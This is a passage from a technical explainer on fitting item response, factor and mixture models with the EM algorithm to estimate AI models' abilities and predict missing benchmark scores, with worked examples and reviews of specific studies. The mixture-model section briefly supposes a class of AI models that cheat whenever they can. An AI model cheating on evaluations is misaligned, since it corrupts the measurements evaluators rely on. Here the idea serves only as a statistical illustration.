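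Running EM again from other starting points helps with a saddle point or a low peak, because some starts will lead to a higher likelihood. On a level ridge, it only produces more answers with the same likelihood. Testing some models on both benchmarks can fix this, as can adding an assumption and stating it. In the 1977 discussion, Stephen Fienberg also distinguished likelihoods with several separate solutions from those with a ridge of solutions because the data don't identify the parameters.

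### Harmless symmetries

Some ties in the likelihood are harmless. If a statistical model gives each AI model one ability and each benchmark a loading, reversing the sign of every ability and loading doesn't change the predicted scores. With two abilities, one can also rotate the axes. If the latent variable is a class instead of a scale, one can relabel the classes, so a solution with three classes has six equivalent versions. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty, so one can shift the scale or stretch it and shrink the slopes to match.

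Researchers remove these symmetries by convention. Ho and colleagues choose a zero point and fix the slope of one benchmark. Cai and colleagues, who use four abilities, choose four anchor benchmarks and require each to depend on only one ability, with a non-negative loading. They also fix the variance of the abilities at 1. The convention cannot change any prediction, but it does affect which direction is called "mathematical ability".

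To tell a symmetry from a real ambiguity, one can compare what two runs with the same likelihood predict for the empty cells:

| Situation | Likelihoods from different starts | Predictions for empty cells | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower peak or saddle point | Differ | Usually differ | Try more starts and keep the highest |
| Tied peaks | Equal | Differ | Collect more data |
| Flat direction | Equal | Can differ with every start | Collect more data or add an assumption |
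| Symmetry | Equal | Equal | Choose a convention |

Comparing the parameters would be misleading, because two runs can have loadings of opposite sign and still predict the same value for every score, or have nearly identical loadings and predict different values for the cells that matter.

### Likelihoods with a single peak

For a few statistical models, the starting point hardly matters. One is the Rasch model, a simple item response formula with only an ability and a difficulty, when ability is assumed to follow a normal distribution with a fixed mean and spread. The log-probability of each result is a concave function of ability and difficulty, meaning that it never curves upwards, and the logarithm of the normal distribution is also concave. A theorem by András Prékopa implies that integrating over the unknown abilities preserves this property. The log-likelihood of the difficulties therefore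 has only one peak, whichever cells are empty, although the peak is at infinity if there is an item that every AI model passes.

The proof fails when each item has its own slope. The formula then multiplies an unknown slope by an unknown ability, and with that product the log-likelihood is generally not concave. Ho and colleagues estimate slopes and Cai and colleagues estimate loadings, so the proof doesn't apply to either study.

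Probabilistic principal component analysis is safe for a different reason. It assumes that scores depend linearly on a few normally distributed abilities, plus noise of the same size on every benchmark. Tipping and Bishop showed in 1999 that, with complete data, the likelihood of this model has no local maxima below the global maximum. Its maxima are rotations of one another, and all other stationary points are saddle points. A random start will almost certainly avoid the saddle points, but a start with all loadings at zero stays at zero, as in Murray's example. The result also requires equal noise. In factor analysis, which lets the noise differ between benchmarks, small samples can produce several solutions, as Fienberg noted.

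Suppose two tasks are each scored pass or fail, some models attempted only one of them, and the aim is to estimate the probabilities of the four possible outcomes. Hoşten and Sullivant proved that the likelihood for such a table almost always has exactly one maximum, however many categories each variable has. This result requires the probabilities to be unrestricted, so it fails when they must be derived from hidden classes.

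### Mixtures of hidden classes

A mixture model assumes that each case belongs to one of several unobserved classes. It would suit AI models that came in distinct types, such as those that cheat whenever they can and those that hardly ever do. The E-step computes the probability that each case belongs to each class, and the M-step refits the classes using these probabilities as weights. If all classes start with identical parameters, the E-step gives every case the same class probabilities, the M-step updates all the classes in the same way, and they never separate, so analysts usually start from random values.

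Different random starting values can lead EM to very different results. *Maximum Likelihood for Matrices with Rank Constraints* (2012) describes repeated EM runs on a table of counts with three hidden classes. One solution, with a log-likelihood of about −84,650, came up 3,521 times, and another, with −86,584, came up 2,293 times. The second fits far worse, but an analyst who ran EM only once would have had a substantial chance of getting it.

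In *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm* (2014), Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu studied how close to the truth EM has to start. One of their cases has two equally large classes, centred at equal distances on opposite sides of zero and far apart compared with their spread. If the starting estimate of a centre is off by no more than a quarter of that centre's distance from zero, EM approaches the truth at a steady rate until only the error due to limited data remains. EM therefore stops close to the truth, whether or not it finds the highest peak of the likelihood. But the analyst needs some other method to find a starting estimate that accurate.

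With three or more classes, random starts are much less dependable. Jin and colleagues proved in 2016 that even with unlimited data and equally large, well-separated classes, the likelihood can have local maxima that are arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, if two clusters are close together and a third is far away, one fitted class may cover both neighbours while two share the distant cluster. To fix this, one of those two would have to move to the neighbouring clusters across the empty space, where the likelihood is lower. Jin and colleagues also showed that the chance of success from a random start can shrink exponentially with the number of classes. This may be because random starting points rarely cover every class. If ten points are drawn at random from ten equally large classes, the chance of hitting each class exactly once is 0.04%.

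Recent work avoids this problem by fitting more classes than there are. Zhou, Xu, Fazel and Du proved in 2025 that a variant of EM that takes one gradient step per round will find well-separated classes from a random start if the number of fitted classes is on the order of m log m, where m is the true number. That is also roughly how many random draws it takes to hit every class at least once, about 29 on average for ten classes. However, the fitted classes no longer correspond one to one to real types, so the method can describe the distribution of the data well but can't be used to count how many kinds of model exist.

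### How empty cells create false optima

Incomplete score tables can have false optima that a complete table would have ruled out. If a model has results on only three items, many combinations of several abilities will explain those results almost perfectly, including extreme combinations that predict nonsense for the other items. False optima can appear when a table has many such rows. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, warn that when most cells are missing, even the highest point of the likelihood may be a poor estimate. They therefore study whether a practical algorithm can reach a region where the likelihood is well behaved, rather than trying to find the highest point.

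Their statistical model covers pass-fail results, counts and other kinds of data. For passes and fails, the chance of success of model i on item j is an S-shaped function of

ζⱼ + xᵢ · yⱼ,

where ζⱼ measures how easy the item is, xᵢ lists the model's abilities and yⱼ lists the item's loadings. The algorithm has three stages:

1. A singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best summarise a table, supplies rough values for all parameters. Huang and Gu apply it twice, because the S-shaped curve distorts the simple structure that a single decomposition would pick up.
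2. A refinement step improves these values until they are accurate for every row.
3. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that improves the fit, finishes the job.

The refinement is needed because a start can be good on average and still be far off for a few models with little data. Near such a start, the observed cells may misrepresent the slope and curvature of the likelihood. Huang and Gu prove that gradient descent from a start that is accurate in every row stays in the good region without a penalty to keep it there. It quickly approaches the true parameters until only the statistical error remains. The endpoint also yields valid confidence intervals for abilities and for the expected results in empty cells. Huang and Gu try these intervals out on language-model data.

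The proof assumes that every cell has the same chance of being filled, independently of all others. Public score tables violate this assumption because their gaps follow patterns. If two groups of benchmarks share no models, there is a flat direction between them that no choice of starting point can remove. The theory fits best when the evaluator controls the gaps, for instance by giving each model a random sample of questions to save money.

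### Starting points in AI studies

Studies that estimate AI abilities or predict missing scores use quite different methods to guard against poor starting values. Not all of them use EM, but their objectives involve the same products of unknowns and can have the same defects.

Cai and colleagues use a relative of EM that replaces the M-step with small gradient steps. They run it from five random starts for each of six combinations of settings and keep the run with the highest likelihood. Thirty runs give reasonable protection against poor solutions that many starts reach. If only one random start in 20 led to the best solution, five runs would miss it with a probability of 77% and thirty independent runs with a probability of 21%. But if two solutions tie, as in Murray's example, keeping only one run hides one of them, and random error in the estimated likelihood determines which. Reporting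 the other runs as well would show how much the solutions differ.

BenchPress, the prediction method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, alternates between fitting numbers for the models and numbers for the benchmarks, and averages the results over several random starts. Averaging is sensible for prediction because it can reduce the expected error. If half of the runs predict +1 for a missing score and half predict −1, their average of 0 has a smaller expected squared error than picking one of the two at random. But 0 may be unlikely under every individual run, and a run that fits badly gets the same weight as one that fits well. The average also hides how much the runs disagree unless one reports their spread next to it. Averaging does not work for abilities or loadings, since two equivalent solutions with opposite signs would cancel out.

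*Submodular Benchmark Selection* runs EM once, starting from the covariance of each pair of benchmarks among the models that have both scores. Each pair draws on a different set of models, so the covariances can be inconsistent. For example, if benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C cannot correlate at −0.9 in a single set of models, but separate sets can produce all three correlations. The program corrects this by raising the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of certain combinations of scores, to at least a small positive value. If there are fewer models than benchmarks, it also shrinks all covariances towards zero.

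This start uses the data and is probably close to a good solution when most pairs of benchmarks have many models in common. On Murray's table, EM would reach the saddle point from this start and stay there. If two benchmarks have no models in common, their covariance starts at zero. The likelihood cannot correct that value, so the final estimate partly reflects it. A second run from a different start would reveal both problems.

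Ho and colleagues also use one fixed start, with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, and fit the curve by least squares with a penalty on large parameter values. This start predicts 50% for every model on every benchmark. The symmetry does no harm because real scores immediately move the parameters away from it, and the positive slopes steer the fit away from the mirror-image solution, in which models with higher ability score lower. Anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same answer, but a single start can't show whether another solution exists or fits better.

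The penalty can also hide a flat direction. If a group of old models and benchmarks had almost no results in common with the newer ones, one could raise all the old abilities and difficulties by the same amount and hardly worsen the fit. The penalty would then determine the gap between the generations. The error bars of Ho and colleagues would not show this, because they measure how far one can move a single model's ability before the loss rises by 5%. Moving one old model away from the benchmarks it was tested on quickly worsens the fit, even if the whole group could move freely. Repeating the fit with a weaker penalty would be a better test, since the gap would change if it depended on the penalty.

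## Estimating abilities with item response and factor models

An item response model describes results on single items, which an AI model either passes or fails, while a factor model describes whole benchmark scores. Both use one or a few abilities to account for each row of the score table. EM can fit both, although several prominent studies of AI abilities use other algorithms.

### Item response models

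In the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, the chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between an AI model's ability z and the item's difficulty b. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(z − b))).

The discrimination, a, is the item's loading. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of passing if a is 0.5 and an 88% chance if a is 2. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the one-parameter formula. With several abilities, a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + d replaces a(z − b), where each a is the loading on one ability and a higher d means an easier item.

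*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these formulas on eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, so the latent variables are closer to dispositions than to abilities, but the equations are the same. The one-parameter model fitted significantly worse on all eight benchmarks, and the discriminations within each benchmark varied about tenfold.

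### The linear factor model

For benchmark scores, the simplest choice is a straight line. The score of model i on benchmark j is

xᵢⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼzᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μⱼ is the benchmark's average, λⱼ its loading and eᵢⱼ normally distributed noise with variance ψⱼ. If ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the covariance of benchmarks j and k is λⱼλₖ, so the loadings determine every correlation in the table. For 133 benchmarks, a factor model with one ability has 399 parameters, against 9,044 for an unrestricted normal distribution.

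The E-step has a simple formula. Given a model's observed scores, its ability is normally distributed with

precision = 1 + Σ λⱼ²/ψⱼ,

mean = [Σ λⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)/ψⱼ] / precision,

where precision is one divided by the variance and both sums run over the benchmarks that have scores. Take benchmarks with a standard deviation of 1, a loading of 0.8 and therefore a noise variance of 0.36. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on one of them has an expected ability of 0.80, with a variance of 0.36. A second score just as high raises the expected ability to 0.98 and lowers the variance to 0.22. The M-step then fits a regression of each benchmark's scores on ability, using the expected abilities and expected squared abilities of the models that ran it.

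A straight line relating ability to score can predict scores above 100% or below 0%. Studies of AI models therefore often use an S-shaped curve instead, but the E-step then has no exact formula.

### Bock and Aitkin's algorithm

It might seem simplest to estimate all abilities and difficulties together by maximum likelihood. The trouble is that every new model brings a new unknown ability, so more models don't necessarily make the difficulties more accurate. Suppose many models take two items that follow the one-parameter model. Those that pass both or neither get infinite abilities and contribute nothing to the estimated difficulties. A model that passes exactly one gets an ability halfway between the two difficulties, so the fitted chance that it passed item 1 is

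1 / (1 + exp(−(b₂ − b₁)/2)).

The true share is 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₂ − b₁))), without the division by 2, so the estimated gap between the difficulties has to be twice the real one to match the data, however many models take the test. The error shrinks as the number of items grows and is negligible for a benchmark of several hundred items.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by averaging over the possible abilities instead of estimating each one. An early version by Bock and Lieberman in 1970 solved the equations for all items at once, which was practical only for short tests. Bock and Aitkin (1981), in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item Parameters*, used EM to make longer tests manageable. Their algorithm replaces the continuous range of abilities with a grid of values zₖ, each with a prior weight πₖ, and then repeats three steps:

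1. For each model i and grid value k, multiply πₖ by the probability of each of the model's results at ability zₖ. Divide by the total over the grid, so that the model's weights wᵢₖ add up to 1.
2. For each item j, add up the weights of the models that ran it to get nⱼₖ, the expected number of models at ability zₖ. Add up the weights of those that passed to get rⱼₖ, the expected number of passes there.
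3. For each item separately, choose the difficulty (and the discrimination, if there is one) that maximises Σₖ [rⱼₖ log P(zₖ) + (nⱼₖ − rⱼₖ) log(1 − P(zₖ))].

The first two steps form the E-step, and the third is the M-step.

If a model did not run an item, that item contributes a factor of 1 to the product in the expectation step, because the probabilities of a pass and a fail add up to 1. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) leaves missing answers out of the product in this way when it uses EM to fit item response models to incomplete questionnaire data. In the maximisation step, the model is also left out of that item's counts. The missing result therefore doesn't need to be filled in, but the review *Item Response Theory* (2021) points out that the different subsets of items must overlap enough to link them.

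Woodruff and Hanson (1996), in *Estimation of Item Response Models Using the EM Algorithm for Finite Mixtures*, showed that the procedure is ordinary EM for a mixture in which ability can take only the grid values. The M-step can also re-estimate the prior weights by setting πₖ to the average of wᵢₖ over all models. Bock and Aitkin favoured estimating the distribution of ability from the data, since there may be no good reason to assume it is normal.

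Woodruff and Hanson recommend at least about 20 grid values. AI benchmarks can require more because they often have far more items than a school test. With 1,000 items close to a model's level, the posterior standard deviation of its ability is only about 0.06, whereas 20 evenly spaced values from −4 to 4 are 0.42 apart. Nearly all the weight then falls on the nearest grid value, so the result depends on where the grid values are placed.

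### One round by hand

Suppose the grid has three abilities, −1, 0 and 1, with prior weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A model passes an item of difficulty 0 and fails an item of difficulty 1, and the one-parameter formula applies:

| Ability | Prior | Chance of passing the first | Chance of failing the second | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.059 | 0.18 |
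| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.183 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.27 |

The posterior weights are the products divided by their total, 0.333. They also give a prediction for another item of difficulty 0 that the model has not run:

0.18 × 0.27 + 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.52.

The prediction would have been 50% before any results. It barely changes after these results, because a model of average ability would often pass one item and fail a harder one.

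A model that failed the easier item and passed the harder one would get the same posterior weights. For models that ran the same items, the ability estimate in the one-parameter model depends only on the number of passes. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination.

For the M-step, suppose ten models ran both items. Three passed both, four passed only the first and three passed neither. Adding up their posterior weights gives the expected counts:

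| Ability | Expected models | Expected passes, first item | Expected passes, second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

In the one-parameter model, an item's best difficulty is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. At a difficulty of 0, these ten models would pass the first item 5.2 times on average, but they passed it seven times, so its difficulty falls to −0.86. At a difficulty of 1, they would pass the second item 3.06 times on average, and they passed it three times, so its difficulty rises only to 1.03. The next round starts by recomputing the posterior weights with these difficulties.

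After the last round, the posterior weights also give the ability estimates. The model in the first table has an average ability of 0.10. Woodruff and Hanson note that such estimates leave out part of the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the item parameters were known exactly.

### Perfect records and saturated benchmarks

If a model passes every item it runs, the maximum likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities of passing each item, which all rise with ability, so a higher ability always fits better. Perfect scores are increasingly common in AI testing, where strong models saturate benchmarks (score close to full marks).

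A prior distribution makes the estimate finite. If a model passes 100 items of difficulty 0 and ability has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its most probable ability is 3.4. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 4.5. The results only rule out low abilities, so the prior largely determines how high the estimate goes. A prior also cannot separate two models that both passed the same 100 items, since they get the same estimate.

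Estimates of item parameters can also diverge to infinity. This can happen to an item's difficulty if every model passes or fails it, and to its discrimination if all the models above some ability pass it and all those below fail, because a steeper curve then always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on the item parameters and tested them by splitting the models into two halves. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of it remained in the other. Without priors, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, so most of their estimated discrimination was due to chance. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

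Adding priors to EM changes only the M-step, which then maximises Q plus the logarithm of the prior density. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) uses this version with two or three parameters per item.

More informative data would help more than a prior. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability that a model gives to the correct option of a multiple-choice question, where available, instead of only a pass or fail. This distinguishes a model that gives 90% to each correct answer from one that gives 99%, even though both may have perfect scores. An infinite ability estimate would also fit these data badly, because it implies a probability of 100%. However, this method requires access to the probabilities, and open-ended tasks have no fixed list of options.

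*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to predict models' abilities from transcripts, the records of how a model reached its answers. To imitate saturation with older data, the study called an item saturated if the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved it. It then predicted the abilities of models released in the following half-year, using only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated item. The abilities treated as true values came from an item response model fitted to the remaining, harder items.

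The best predictor was a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. Its mean squared error across 16 new models and four subjects was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. The baseline is weak because new models tend to be stronger than old ones, so a trend line might have done better.

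The method failed in early 2025, when the comparison first included reasoning models, which differ from earlier models in working through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others, and the judge underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. Transcripts can be used to rank models with perfect scores, but evaluators most need a warning when capabilities advance suddenly, and the method may miss such an advance.

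### Four abilities, with model size and training data

Benchmark scores are averages over many items, so a pass-fail formula does not fit them directly. Cai and colleagues use the beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. For benchmark j, the expected score of a model with abilities z is

m = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) / (1 + exp(−(λⱼ · z + dⱼ))),

where γⱼ is the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 with four answer options, λⱼ lists the benchmark's loadings and dⱼ measures how easy it is. The variance around m is m(1 − m)/(1 + φⱼ). If m is 0.5 and φⱼ is 50, the standard deviation is 7 percentage points.

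In this study, a model's ability vector is the sum of a family effect, which all models in its family share, and a part that depends on the logarithm of its size (the number of parameters), the logarithm of its training data (the number of tokens, or pieces of text), and the product of these logarithms. The family effect is the only latent variable, so two models from the same family with the same size and amount of data have identical abilities. This structure lets the method predict scores for a model that nobody has tested, as long as other members of its family have results. The 285 models belong to 170 families, partly because the study counts a fine-tuned version (one trained further after the main training) as a separate family.

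To choose the number of abilities, Cai and colleagues compared fits with one to twelve of them on the 12 benchmarks using the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. It equals −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 times the number of parameters, and lower is better. The AIC fell sharply from one ability to three and levelled off after four. The table lists the anchor benchmark that defines each of the four abilities and the estimated effects of size and data, with standard errors in brackets:

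| Ability | Anchor | Log size | Log data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Logic and language | BBH | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) | 0.01 (0.05) |

Mathematical ability depends more on training data, while common sense depends more on model size. For instruction following, the first two numbers look small, but the product term is more than four standard errors from zero, so size helps more when there is more data.

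Using these formulas to plan training gives odd results. For a budget of about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the best plan for mathematics is a model with 0.07 billion parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, while the best plan for common sense is a model with 4.45 billion parameters trained on 0.15 trillion tokens. Each plan lies at an edge of the study's allowed range. The optimum tends to be at an edge when ability is almost a linear function of the two logarithms, so these plans follow largely from the shape of the formula.

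### Gradient steps in place of the M-step

Unlike in Bock and Aitkin's algorithm, the M-step in this model does not split into one small problem per item, because the effects of size and data influence every benchmark. Cai and colleagues therefore take gradient steps, using how the log-likelihood changes as each parameter changes.

The E-step survives in the calculation of that direction. The program draws 10,000 possible family effects at random from the current normal distribution and computes how probable each draw makes a family's scores. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then approximately

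Σₖ wₖ × (gradient of the log-probability of the scores given draw k),

where the weight wₖ is the probability of the scores under draw k divided by the total over all draws. These are the posterior weights of the E-step, with random draws in place of a grid. EM would hold them fixed and search for the best parameters. The gradient method takes one step, adjusts the parameters to respect the anchors and other constraints, and computes new weights.

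It loses the guarantee that the likelihood never falls, because random draws make the gradient noisy and a step can be too long. The program takes 20,000 steps, shortens them when progress stalls, and returns the average over the last fifth of the steps. If a family has many results, only a few of the 10,000 draws may fit them well, which makes the gradient noisier for that family.

### How well the predictions worked

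Cai and colleagues tested the method on models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. For each test, they left out the model and those derived from it but kept smaller models in the same family. They computed 95% prediction intervals by sampling parameters from their estimated distribution, then family effects from the posterior, then scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Most were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. On both, scores did not rise smoothly with model size.

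Most of the interval width came from the scatter of scores around their expected values, and little came from errors in the parameter estimates, so adding more models of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much. The test models came out in 2024. The method needs each model's size and amount of training data, which developers of the strongest commercial models usually keep secret.

The family effects also help compare models. In the Yi-1.5 family, the chat version had clearly higher instruction-following ability than the base version, while the other three abilities hardly differed. An overall average would have combined these results.

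### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks, replacing the chance of a pass with the benchmark score. Each model has a single ability, which they call capability (C). Epoch AI publishes the results on a different scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's documentation lists 41 benchmarks, three more than the study used.

The penalised least-squares fit to the 1,324 scores takes a few seconds. It gives every score the same weight, although a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 points on a benchmark with 30 items and 0.9 points on one with 3,000. Weighting by the number of items would overcorrect, because differences in testing software and models' special strengths also cause errors, which adding items doesn't reduce.

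As a check, Ho and colleagues compared capability with time horizons, which measure how long a task takes a human if an AI model can complete it at a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.85. The formula is

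time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

which gives about four minutes for the original GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone reached an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

This is evidence that the index captures something beyond the benchmarks used to build it. But both quantities rise with release date, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test.

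The prediction errors also show what a single score leaves out. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index also probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most scores on them are close to zero, where the curve is flat and a wide range of difficulties fits almost equally well.

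*FrontierCS 2* applies a similar index to a small table of results. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 48 tasks, most of which require them to beat the code published with a research paper. Every run failed on 16 of the tasks. The statistical model keeps the difficulties of these tasks finite by using how close each failed run came to passing, along with priors that tie the difficulties within a task to one another. The estimates for single tasks are still so uncertain that Mang and colleagues do not rank them.

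### Skills that a model either has or lacks

A cognitive diagnosis model replaces each ability scale with a list of skills that an AI model either has or lacks. A table called the Q-matrix records which skills each item requires. In the DINA model, a common version, an AI model with all the required skills passes item j with probability cⱼ, and any other AI model passes it with probability gⱼ.

Suppose an item requires both algebra and geometry, with c = 0.9 and g = 0.2, and a model has each of the four combinations of skills with a prior probability of 1/4. If it passes, the probability that it has both skills is

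(¼ × 0.9) / (¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.2) = 0.6.

If a model fails an item that requires both algebra and geometry, we cannot tell from that item which skill the model lacks. Finding out requires items that need only algebra or only geometry.

EM works in principle if all possible combinations of skills replace the grid of abilities, but K skills have 2ᴷ combinations, or about 268 million for 28 skills. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) analysed 2,765 models on 903 of the hardest items in the MATH benchmark, using 28 skills. An exact E-step would have required more than 700 billion weights, one for each pairing of a model with a combination of skills.

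A stochastic variant of EM draws each skill of each model at random, with a probability based on the model's results and the current values of everything else. It then draws each entry of the Q-matrix in the same way. It keeps running averages of how many models have all the skills for an item and how many of those passed, and the M-step divides the second by the first to update cⱼ. The same calculation for models that lack at least one of the skills updates gⱼ. No step has to go through all the combinations of skills.

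The skills come from the text of the items. A language model turns each question and its solution into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, a clustering program groups similar items, and each group is treated as one skill. This gives an initial Q-matrix, which serves as a prior that fitting the model to the results can change.

In simulations with known skills, the method usually recovered individual skills well, but not always complete profiles. With 30 skills, 1,000 items and noisy results (c = 0.7 and g = 0.3), it got 98% of individual skills right, but the complete profile right for only about 61% of models. Increasing the number of models from 1,000 to 3,000 barely helped, while doubling the number of items raised the share of correct profiles to 94%. With less noise (c = 0.8 and g = 0.2), 1,000 items were enough to get 98% of profiles right. The real data had 903 items and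 28 skills, so the reliability of a complete profile depends on how noisy the items are. It also depends on whether models either have or lack each skill, as the simulations assumed.

### When to use EM

EM works best with one or two abilities and many pass-fail items, because it can refit the items one at a time. With 5,000 items of two parameters each, Newton's method on all the items at once would need a matrix with 100 million entries. EM also has no step length to tune. An M-step that stops slightly early can make the likelihood fall, so a small fall is not necessarily a sign of a programming error. In *An Anchored Logistic Family*, the largest fall over 87 rounds was 0.00015.

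Direct maximisation is often easier when parameters affect many items or must satisfy extra constraints. Software can now compute the gradient automatically from the likelihood formula. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) uses a grid of 41 ability values, much like Bock and Aitkin, but maximises the marginal likelihood with a general-purpose optimiser because this makes it easy to add a constraint. Newton's method suits Mang and colleagues' model, which has only 176 strengths and task parameters.

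With a long benchmark, estimating abilities and item parameters together is also reasonable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) alternates between the two, using normal priors to keep the estimates from diverging. This procedure resembles EM, except that it uses a single best value for each ability instead of averaging over many possible values. Regularised least squares also uses single best values when fitting benchmark scores. It is quick and needs no detailed assumptions about noise, but a sum of squares alone does not provide the likelihood needed for AIC and standard errors.

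The grid becomes too large when the model has several abilities. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes EM as very fast for small and medium data sets but likely to scale poorly as abilities are added. Random draws can replace the grid, as in *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which estimates two latent variables from the accuracy of language models and the length of their reasoning. The posterior can also be approximated with a simpler distribution, as in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026). The program then maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and if the approximation is poor, the parameters that maximise the bound can differ from those that maximise the likelihood.

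Bayesian sampling is slower, but it is often the better choice when there are few models and the uncertainty matters. It produces many plausible sets of abilities and item parameters instead of one best solution, so uncertainty about the difficulties carries over to the abilities. Sampling can also get stuck. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the index to four abilities and places human groups on the same scales. Four of its ten sampling runs settled on a second solution, which shifted by months to years the dates when AI is forecast to overtake the human groups. This does not imply a 40% probability for the second solution, because the number of runs that end at a solution depends on where they started.

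## Predicting the scores that are missing

Often people need only the missing scores, not the abilities themselves. The usual task is then to predict a model's remaining scores from the few it already has and the scores of many other models. If this works well, a laboratory can run five benchmarks on each new version of a model instead of fifty.

One approach is to estimate the correlations between all benchmarks, using EM if the table has many gaps. Another is to assume that two or three numbers per model largely determine all its scores. Two studies from 2026, one for each approach, used a public score table called BenchPress and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. One study's predictions were hardly better than guessing each benchmark's average, while the other's were typically within five points of the actual scores.

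### Predicting from correlations

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Alex Smola puts every benchmark on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation among the models tested so far. The predictions for a new model are then

ẑₘ = Rₘₒ (Rₒₒ + 0.01·I)⁻¹ zₒ,

where zₒ holds the model's observed scores, ẑₘ the predicted ones and R the correlations between benchmarks, while I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Apart from the 0.01, this is the conditional mean that EM computes in its E-step. Suppose a model has run one benchmark and scored 1.5 standard deviations above average. On a second benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, its predicted score is about 1.2 standard deviations above average.

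If the correlations are right, the conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error of any linear prediction, even when the scores are not normally distributed. This matters because Smola's tests rejected normality for all 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge, and for all 56 tasks of MTEB, which evaluates programs that turn text into lists of numbers.

The correlations have to come from the table. If at least 90% of the cells are filled and there are at least as many models as benchmarks, Smola computes each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks. Otherwise, EM estimates all the correlations together, which also uses models that have a score on only one of the two.

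Small errors in the correlations can make predictions much worse, because the formula inverts part of the matrix. Suppose benchmarks A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.75 with benchmark C. The best prediction of C gives A and B a weight of 0.38 each and explains 57% of C's variance. With few models, the estimated correlations with C might be 0.8 and 0.7 instead. Without the 0.01 added to the diagonal, the weights would then be 2.88 and −2.12, so the prediction would depend heavily on the small difference between a model's scores on A and B. It would explain 82% of the variance according to the estimated correlations, but only 32% in reality. Adding the 0.01 reduces the weights to 2.04 and −1.29 and raises the variance actually explained to 46%.

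Small eigenvalues cause the trouble, because inverting a matrix means dividing by them. The matrix for A and B has eigenvalues of 1.98 and 0.02, and the 0.01 raises the smaller one to 0.03. Smola puts a floor under the eigenvalues during EM for the same purpose, and sets it to 0.001 if fewer than half of the cells are filled or if there are fewer models than benchmarks. Having fewer models than benchmarks is especially risky, because some combination of benchmarks will then appear not to vary at all, and without protection the formula would treat this coincidence as an exact relationship. In that case Smola also shrinks all covariances between benchmarks by multiplying them by 1 − α, where α is the number of benchmarks minus the number of models, divided by the number of benchmarks. With 106 models and 114 benchmarks, α is 0.07.

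### Five benchmarks on four tables

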